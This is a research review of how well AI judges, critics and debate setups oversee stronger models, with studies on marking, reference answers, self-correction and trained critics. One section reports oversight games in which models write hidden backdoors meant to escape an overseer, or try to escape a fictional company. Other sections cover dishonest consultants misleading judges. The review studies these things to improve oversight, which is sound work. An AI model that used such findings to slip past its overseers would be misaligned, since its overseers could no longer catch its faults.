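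The model probably couldn't judge its own answers that well. Davidson and colleagues created the false scores by altering the correct ones, whereas the wrong answers in the trivia test were the ones the model had found most plausible. An overseer's task is closer to the trivia test, because the overseen system only submits answers that it judges correct, and the overseer may judge them correct for the same reasons. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, made by different companies, were each over 90% accurate on past share prices, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

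Models can also keep accepting an outdated answer after they stop giving it. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both answers when asked whether each was correct. The largest models had a milder version of this problem with weekly music charts. They rejected a random song from the top ten more often than a song that had held the given position a week earlier or later. An overseer with this weakness would do better to write its own answer and compare it with the submitted one than to judge the submitted answer directly.

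Extra reasoning didn't help much. At higher reasoning settings, OpenAI's models became more likely to accept true statements and false ones alike.

### Oversight across a measured capability gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They designed four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and had 14 models play each other in both roles. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings, one as an overseer and one as an opponent.

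They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game changes with general ability. If the line is steeper for opponents than for overseers, oversight gets harder as models improve, even if both sides gain the same amount of general ability.

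They also use the lines to estimate the success of **nested oversight**, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and an overseer beats an equally able opponent 91% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 400 points. Against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, the overseer at each stage leads by 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chance that both stages succeed rises to 58%.

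A third stage would lower the chance to 56%, because every stage has to succeed. If overseers had no initial lead over equally able opponents, even a second stage would lower the chance.

The table gives the estimated success of nested oversight when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
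|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Discusses with other players who the hidden enemy is, then votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Reads arguments from two AI systems and decides which side is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | States whether a program contains a backdoor (a hidden harmful behaviour) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Takes actions to stop an AI system escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Backdoor Code is the only test in which the judge gives just a verdict on a piece of work. The judge in Debate also gives a verdict, but has the debaters' arguments to help. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The results therefore don't show that debate works five times as well as inspecting code.

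All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so no overseer in the experiment faced an opponent 400 points stronger. In the Backdoor Code games that Engels and colleagues ran, overseers won much more than 10% of the time, and even the strongest opponents won no more than about half their games against the weakest overseers.

The Backdoor Code estimate is also hard to interpret as a measure of judging. To win, an opponent had to write a backdoor that passed the program's normal tests, produced a wrong result on a chosen input, and escaped the overseer's notice. Stronger models won more often because they were better at the first two. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models. That differs from what Zhou and colleagues found for honest mistakes, perhaps because most of these backdoors were simple enough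 for a person to spot. The game also has no penalty for false alarms, so an overseer could always win by calling every program suspicious.

### Giving marks

Most of these experiments use questions with a single right answer or a clear rule for what counts as right. Real work often has several flaws, and the overseer has to decide how much each one matters.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to mark 224 answers that high-school students had written in mathematics exams. The models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, so they didn't need to solve the problems. None of them matched the human expert's mark on more than 38% of the answers. Qwen 3.5 Plus, the best of the four, was off by two or more marks on 26% of the answers, and GPT-5.2 on 41%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, they gave the same mark as the expert on 82% and never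 differed by two marks or more.

Some of the worst results came from judges that had found the mistake. One student wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, and so did the rest of the question with the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro described this as a major error but gave 11 marks out of 14 because the later steps followed logically. The expert gave 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general rule, and also made a mistake in a sum. Gemini pointed out both problems but gave 10 marks, while the expert gave 5.

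In cases like these, a verdict-only overseer passes on the wrong mark and discards the good diagnosis. A teacher who read Gemini's explanation could have corrected the mark in seconds. The disagreement is partly about marking policy, since some teachers would penalize an early slip less than this scheme did. But an overseer's tolerance for errors matters a lot when its score decides whether work goes ahead. When Gemini was told to verify the steps before scoring, the share of answers on which it was off by at least two marks rose from 29% to 35%.

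The judges did better on solutions written by AI models. Gemini matched the expert on 68% of them, compared with 38% of the students' answers. Mao and colleagues suggest that AI models make more predictable mistakes than students do. The higher agreement may be encouraging for AI oversight, but the solutions came from fairly small models, such as Qwen3-8B, that were much weaker than the judges. The test therefore doesn't show how well the same judges would mark a stronger system's work.

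### Judging research proposals

Research proposals have no marking scheme, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and the test includes only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with it 60% of the time.

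With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's score was at the upper edge of what luck could explain.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had made a serious effort. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and had no web search. More effort might improve the models' scores, but it might also change the researchers' preferences, which the test uses as the correct answers.

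Baig and colleagues built the test because they expect automated safety research to require models that can evaluate ideas as well as produce them. *TASTE* tests only evaluation, so it does not show whether models are better at producing ideas than at judging them.

The model also has to judge the proposals before anyone has carried them out. Researchers' preferences may be an imperfect guide to which proposals would succeed, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Carrying out both proposals in each pair would be a much better test, but a very expensive one.

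On simpler tasks, there is evidence that models can be better at producing answers than at judging them. In Song and colleagues' trivia test, Qwen2-7B answered 29% of the questions correctly but gained almost nothing from judging its own answers. On hard reasoning questions, the judges tested by Zhou and colleagues did worse than chance. By contrast, the model that Razin and colleagues trained on Hamiltonian cycles could recognise a correct cycle but never produced one. A model that is good at one job may not be good at the other, so anyone choosing a role for an overseer needs to test both.

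An overseer with poor judgement can still help by proposing alternatives if there is a reliable way to measure which is best, as with the delivery routes. Research proposals have no such measure, so someone has to judge the overseer's proposals too. Fable 5's score on *TASTE* gives little reason to leave that to a model.

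## Tests of judges that have a second answer to compare

AI judges often compare an answer with their own solution, so researchers have tested whether judges do better when they write out a full solution first, when a person gives them a correct one, or when another model argues about the answer. All these tests use the extra material only to help the judge reach a verdict, not to replace the original output.

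### Solving the problem first

A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge other solutions to it. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the better of two answers. The models picked the wrong one for roughly 15% to 35% of the problems they had solved correctly on their own. They also solved problems less well while evaluating answers than when solving was their only task. When the prompt included the correct answer, every model judged about 95% of pairs correctly.

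They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write its own solution before giving a verdict. Half of its reward depended on the solution and half on the verdict. Its average accuracy on four sets of judging tests rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. The share of solvable problems that it misjudged fell by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict earned a reward. However, the model could see both candidate answers while it wrote its solution, so they may have influenced what it wrote.

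In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in which judges answered the questions separately. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions, with reference answers, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered every question, people marked the answers, and five of the models then acted as judges.

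In one task, a judge saw one correct and one wrong answer and had to pick the correct one. The table gives its agreement with the human markers as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
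| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions they had answered correctly, all five judges did better with their own answer to refer to. On questions they had answered wrongly, four did worse and the fifth did no better, though some of the differences were small. When judges marked one answer at a time, their own answers had no consistent effect.

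An overseer doesn't usually know which of its answers are wrong, so it can't choose to use them only when they help. As the overseen system improves, it will also succeed on more tasks that the overseer gets wrong.

### What a match is worth

An overseer's own answer can be useful even if the overseer is much weaker than the system. Suppose the questions have short answers, and the overseer accepts the system's answer only if it matches the overseer's own. If the overseer is right with probability *a*, whether or not the system is right, its true positive rate is *a*. Its false positive rate, *s*, is the chance that the overseer gives the same wrong answer as the system when the system is wrong. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the system is correct by *a*/*s*.

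If a system is right 90% of the time, its overseer is right only 30% of the time, and *s* is 1%, then 99.6% of the accepted answers are correct. But the overseer rejects 70% of the correct answers. A mismatch is also weak evidence of a mistake, since the system is still right in 86% of those cases.

If the two models often make the same mistakes, most of this benefit disappears. With *s* at 25%, accepted answers are correct only 92% of the time, barely more often than with no overseer.

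Resampling until the answers match would be a bad way to recover the rejected answers, because when the overseer's answer is wrong, resampling can end only if the system makes the same mistake. Passing mismatches to a person or another kind of check would be safer.

### Self-preference and shared mistakes

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or outputs like them. Krumdick and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues as finding that models overrate their own responses. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is. A judge might therefore also favour an unrelated model that writes similarly.

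Krumdick and colleagues found that judges on average accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. This bias was particularly large when judges had no reference, and larger still when they used their own answer as the reference. A human reference reduced it.

Some of this bias may be a preference for familiar writing, but some of it is probably repeated error. If a model makes the same mistake in its reference and in the answer it is judging, the two will agree, and even a judge with no style preference would accept the answer. Rewording the answer might reduce the effect of style, but it wouldn't correct the shared mistake.

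The same bias could make an overseer reject better work. An overseer that treats its own solution as the standard may mistake a stronger system's unfamiliar approach for an error. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. Such a panel would at least stop one model's habits from setting the standard, but it could still reject an approach that none of its members recognised.

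### A trusted reference

Judges did much better with a correct reference, even on questions they couldn't answer. On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, a correct reference raised its agreement with the human markers from 0.30 to 0.83. Krumdick and colleagues also found that the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one. A good reference can therefore make up for a considerable lack of ability, but each of the finance questions and its reference took about an hour to write and check.

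A reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that people confirmed GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges' average agreement with the human markers was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately edited to be wrong. People could therefore save time by checking AI-written references instead of writing their own. But skipping the check is risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 references that GPT-4 had written for a widely used benchmark and found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

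Even a correct reference may leave out other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that a judge limited to references wrongly accepted only 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. They therefore built a grader that accepts answers that match the reference and looks up facts when there is no match. It searches using only the question, so the answer under review can't influence what it finds.

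On new answers, the grader made fewer mistakes overall than the best judge limited to references, because it rejected fewer correct answers. But it was more lenient towards wrong answers, giving them an average score of 0.073 out of 1, compared with 0.027 from that judge. The grader could therefore be a worse choice for an overseer whose main job is to keep bad work out of use.

### Judges that overrule the reference

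A reference helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 models to mark answers against the new references. For example, the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judge should mark "Lehmann" as correct, whatever answer it would give itself.

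GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answer was replaced with a random answer of the same type. The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. With more plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points, depending on the set of questions.

The judges understood the task, since their accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with something they already believed. The problem was worse for famous names and for facts that never change, about which models probably have firmer beliefs. A more explicit instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

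Rejecting an absurd reference is arguably sensible, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges correctly overrule a bad one. But a reference is most useful when the judge is confidently wrong, and that is also when the judge is most likely to overrule it.

Newer models seem much better at this. GPT-5 never lost more than 3 points, and a Qwen model trained to reason at length lost 14 points on the science questions where the ordinary version lost 49. Size alone didn't reliably help. Anyone who gives a weak overseer trusted references should therefore check that it follows them even when it would otherwise answer differently.

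### Debate and consultancy

When nobody has a trusted answer, another model can argue against the one under review, as in debate. Two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. In each round, both write an argument after reading the other's earlier arguments. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because the opponent can expose the lie.

In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this method as a comparison for debate. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a worst-case version of training on human feedback. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

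Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges were more accurate with debate on every task.

Debate looked less impressive when Kenton and colleagues compared it with letting the judge answer alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped all but the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article helped more. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Much of debate's advantage on the reading tasks therefore seems to have come from giving the judge information it couldn't otherwise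 see.

Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. When the model faced an opponent, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices, but they also rejected more correct ones.

Beating consultancy is a low bar, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. It may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Accuracy can mislead too. A judge that believes everything a model says will be right 90% of the time if the model is, even though it provides no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much better the model does by telling the truth:

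score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29. A difference of zero means the model is as likely to convince the judge of the false answer as of the true one.

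They tried this approach on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate did best, and consultancy did worse than the judge alone. It even did worse than giving the judge one argument for one side and no chance to ask questions. The questions may have given the consultant more opportunities to mislead the judge, though this was a small experiment with only one judge.

### A critic that is free to agree

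*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate closer to ordinary oversight. A strong model answers a question, and a second copy of it acts as the critic, agreeing or disagreeing and explaining why. Neither copy has to argue against its own assessment. The judge sees the task, the answer and the arguments, then decides whether the answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this with a form of consultancy in which the model defends its answer without a critic.

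The tests used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The scores in the table's last column give equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Task | Overseen model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
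| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. The first Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge's instructions were worded more simply. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, with false positive rates 7 to 10 points lower than under consultancy.

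Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was when it saw only the answer. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs of models are too few to establish it as a rule. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, because the first two pairs had almost the same gap and only one benefited. It also wasn't enough for the strong model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairs.

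Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't produce the full benefit, so the benefit didn't come only from extra computation. For a single verdict, one independent critique seems to be enough. Because the critic doesn't have to produce a complete rival answer, this form of debate is closer to critiquing an answer than to proposing an alternative.

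### When judges check and when they repeat

When an objection names a specific input, as with the file function, a judge can test it without trusting the critic. In the logic puzzles, the critic could likewise point to an example that didn't fit the proposed rule.

Judges didn't always do their own checking. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem or mostly repeated what it had read. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges checked for themselves in more than 90% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate, where it often relied instead on a critic that was no better at judging than it was.

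Even where debate worked, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, so adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. These results show that a weaker judge can use a good critic, but they provide little evidence on whether it could resist a dishonest one. The critic was also a copy of the model it was checking. When it was wrong, it had usually missed a flaw, as one would expect if the two copies share blind spots.

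In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made the judge's job harder by assigning one of two Claude Opus 4.5 debaters a false claim about science or technology. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Human judges improved, but most AI judges showed no comparable gain.

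Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct one. This happened even though the correct minority started out more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is another reason not to rely on copies of a single overseer.

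Weak judges may find cooperation easier to follow than argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together and give the judge the result. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered it by about 3% for stronger ones. However, two models with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer, which leaves a weak judge with no objection to investigate.

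## Tests of critique and revision

A critique can help a judge reach a verdict. It can also improve the work, but only if someone notices the flaw, works out a fix, and makes the change without damaging the rest. An early OpenAI study measured these skills separately in the same models.

### Flaws that models notice but don't describe

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They also trained each model to identify whether a summary had a flaw, critique the summary, and revise it. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision added that the kingdom was in Minecraft.

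Saunders and colleagues compared the skills by measuring the quality of the answers each one led to. The generator's score is the average quality of a single answer. For the discriminator's score, the model rates two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw. For the critique score, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the less serious flaw is kept. They call the differences between these scores **generator–discriminator–critique gaps**.

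If the discriminator's score is higher than the critique score, the model can tell which answer is worse without being able to say what is wrong with it. That was the case for summaries, and the gap didn't shrink as the models grew. An overseer that only gives verdicts may therefore use knowledge that it would fail to put into a critique. That knowledge needn't be about the flaw, however. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a particular human writer's style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be worse. A verdict reached that way could often be right, but it wouldn't help anyone repair the summary.

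For addition and reading comprehension, by contrast, using critiques to choose answers gave better results than using the models' ratings. This may be because each critique contained a claim that a program could check, such as which digit of a sum was wrong. The program rejected bad critiques, but a rating alone contained no claim for it to check.

Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though people could find fewer flaws in those summaries. That is encouraging, but in this comparison the critic was always as large as the generator. A critic of fixed size had more trouble criticising the summaries of larger models.

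The critiques also helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then listed every flaw they could find. They found the deliberate one 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from a model. The writers judged about the same share of the criticisms to be valid in both cases (73% without help and 71% with it), so people weren't just accepting everything the model suggested. Even with the critiques, they missed more than half of the deliberate flaws on a task that took about ten minutes at most.

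### What a critique adds to a second attempt

The largest models in the study could improve their own summaries by revising them, but the smallest could not. A model kept its original summary whenever it rated the original above the revision. Without this check, the smallest models did especially badly when they revised from a critique. So part of the benefit of revision came from judging the revisions and rejecting bad ones.

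Revising from a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Saunders and colleagues also compared this method with writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which took roughly as much computing and did about as well. Writing eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best seemed to do better than either. The results were noisy, but they give little reason to think critiques were a better use of computing than judging more drafts.

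A revision can also be better than the original simply because the model tried again. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote responses that averaged 72.3 out of 100, then revised the same responses with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback given to the model | Gain in score |
|---|---|
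| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| A critique of this response | +2.78 |

Kim and colleagues trained a critic to write all the specific critiques. Revising with no feedback produced about a third of the critic's apparent benefit. The rest depended on the critique being about the piece being revised, which means the model was using the critique's content.

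On programming problems, Xie and colleagues found that explaining an error was more useful than just reporting it. Their generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 7.9% of a set of hard competition problems (CodeContests) at the first attempt. Revising its programs after seeing their test results raised this to 9.0%. When it first wrote a critique interpreting those results, it reached 11.8% without breaking any correct programs. The tests had already shown whether each program worked, so the critique added something beyond a correct verdict.

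### Models that revise their own answers

An overseer rarely has test results to work from. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, repeating the cycle if necessary. The model has no new information when it criticises its answer. In one test, a model had to write text containing a list of required words, and Self-Refine raised its score from 44 to 67.

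Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced Self-Refine's improvement to the prompts. The request for feedback explained the task more fully than the original request. When they put the fuller explanation in the original request, the first answers scored 81.8, and Self-Refine's critique and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

They also found that some earlier successes had relied on access to the correct answers. The researchers had stopped the process as soon as the model got a question right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this stopping rule, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The table shows accuracy in percent.

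| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised, model decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Much of the gain in the fourth column comes from the stopping rule. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a model that picked a new option at random whenever it was wrong would get half of its missed questions right within two more tries. This would raise GPT-3.5 to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved, and GPT-4 to 91%. GPT-4 actually reached only 85.5%, presumably because it often stuck to its first choice. A reliable verdict can therefore improve accuracy a great deal even if the critique that comes with it is useless.

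Without the stopping rule, every model became less accurate. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answers to mathematics questions, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Accuracy fell much more on common-sense questions, probably because the wrong options were plausible and the request to look for problems made the model more likely to switch to one of them. GPT-4 Turbo lost less accuracy when the prompt was milder, but revision did not help with any prompt that Huang and colleagues tried.

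They also compared revision with other uses of the same amount of computing. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, writing nine responses in all, solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems. The most common answer among nine independent attempts was correct for 88.2% of them, so making more attempts apparently helped more than discussing existing ones.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the wider literature and reached much the same conclusion. They found no convincing case, in general tasks, of a model improving its best first answer using feedback it generated from prompting alone. Many reported successes started from needlessly weak answers. In the revision step of Constitutional AI, for example, a model removed harmful content from responses it had written without instructions to be harmless.

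According to the survey, models can usually repair an answer once they have a reliable account of what is wrong, but they struggle to produce that account themselves. The negative results it cites include a study of code by Olausson and colleagues and one of graph colouring by Stechly and colleagues. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. As with the sudoku puzzles, an answer is easy to check in principle, by going through the connections one at a time.

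Kamoi and colleagues allow for exceptions. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name on its list separately, which is easier than producing a complete and correct list. Tests and search engines also help, since they bring in information from outside the model. Training helps too, though many of the successful projects used more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

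### Newer results on self-correction

More recent experiments have found better results with self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of methods on about 100 questions from each of seven question sets. On average across the models tested, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 75% to 82% on competition mathematics and from 19% to 41% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

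Part of this improvement may again come from weak first answers. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If Tie and colleagues kept that format, an average of 19% suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than poor science, and a second pass could have fixed those fairly easily. On school mathematics, Self-Refine reached 91.7%, but asking the models to reason step by step in a single attempt reached 92.0%.

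Their most useful measurement for choosing an overseer's role is how often revision fixed wrong answers and how often it made right ones wrong. They tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and CoVe, a method in which the model breaks its answer into parts and checks each one. The last column shows the accuracy above which revision does net harm, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Questions | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Claude's accuracy without revision | Break-even accuracy |
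|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 31.6% | 8.1% | 32% | 80% |
| AQUA (reasoning) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81% | 82% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88% | 89% |

On GPQA, these rates would raise Claude's accuracy from 32% to about 51%. On the other two sets, Claude was within about one percentage point of break-even, so revising all its answers would barely change its accuracy.

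RARR, a method that searches the web, fixed 47% of wrong answers overall and spoiled 4.5% of right ones, compared with 41% and 7.5% for CoVe. It therefore breaks even at a starting accuracy of 91%, compared with 84% for CoVe. Outside evidence makes revision useful at higher starting accuracies, but only up to a point. DeepSeek-V3, which was already accurate on most of the tests, gained very little from self-correction. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when strong reasoning models judged their own answers.

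Large tasks with many separate requirements leave more room for improvement. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to build working websites. Without any special training, Qwen3.5-27B passed 30% of the checks on one benchmark with its first draft and 38% after criticising and revising it. A first draft of a website can easily include some working buttons and leave out others, so even an imperfect critic can find many problems.

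### Training a critic on the results of its advice

If the feedback is the bottleneck, one remedy is to train a model to give better feedback. Critiques are hard to score directly, but in programming it is easy to test whether following one leads to working code. Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, uses the result of that test as the reward.

The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic changed during training. First it learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results. Then, for each faulty or correct program, it wrote several different critiques, and the generator revised the program once with each. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all the tests and 0 if it didn't. Training then compared each critique with the others for the same program:

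advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of four critiques lead to working programs, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The successful critiques then have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful ones. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from the comparison. This could become a problem with a very strong generator, which may succeed whatever the critic writes.

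After training, the critic worked without test results. The table gives the outcomes on CodeContests as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| The generator itself | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fully trained critic, one round | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
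| Fully trained critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| Fully trained critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

Self-critique fixed some programs but broke nearly as many. It broke 23% of the programs that were initially correct, while one round with the trained critic broke 11%. Extra computing doesn't explain the trained critic's improvement over self-critique, since five rounds of self-critique reached a success rate of only 9.2%. The trained critic might have done as well by judging fresh drafts, as best-of-8 did for summaries.

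The imitation stage made the critic considerably better at telling correct programs from wrong ones, raising its score from 61 to 69 on a scale that weights both kinds equally. But the generator solved no more problems with the critic's critiques than with critiques it wrote itself. The second stage barely improved the critic's verdicts but made its critiques much more useful. An overseer chosen for the accuracy of its judgments could therefore be a poor critic.

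### A weaker critic and a stronger generator

Xie and colleagues also used the trained critic to critique solutions by GPT-4o, a generator it had never been paired with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the problems unaided, compared with 7.9% for the model they built the critic from. One critique raised GPT-4o's score to 23.0%, and five rounds raised it to 25.5%. An untrained copy of the critic lowered the score slightly, and GPT-4o's own critiques made almost no difference.

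This is the best evidence here that a critic can help a system that is clearly better at the task.

The benefit didn't carry over to every set of problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, the trained critic raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained one raised it to 35.4%. On MBPP+, a set of basic exercises, GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and the trained critic added less than 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Coder also did almost as well as GPT-4o on both sets, so there was hardly any capability gap between them. The evidence that a weaker critic can help a stronger generator therefore comes from a single benchmark.

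Results on MBPP+ also support the warning about revising work that is already good. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.6% after it revised its programs five times using critiques from GPT-4o. On the much harder CodeContests problems, GPT-4o's critiques had raised its accuracy from 7.9% to 12.5%. Five rounds with the trained critic raised accuracy on MBPP+ by about one percentage point. Training had made the critic's feedback less likely to cause the generator to replace a correct program with an incorrect one.

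Before training any critics, Xie and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes as generator and critic, and gave the critic test results. With a 7B critic (one with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training), a 14B generator solved 9% fewer problems and a 32B generator did no better or worse. With a 14B critic, the 32B generator solved 30% more. The generators solved very few of these problems, and a change of 9% could mean one problem out of eleven, so these results are weak evidence about the ideal size of a critic.

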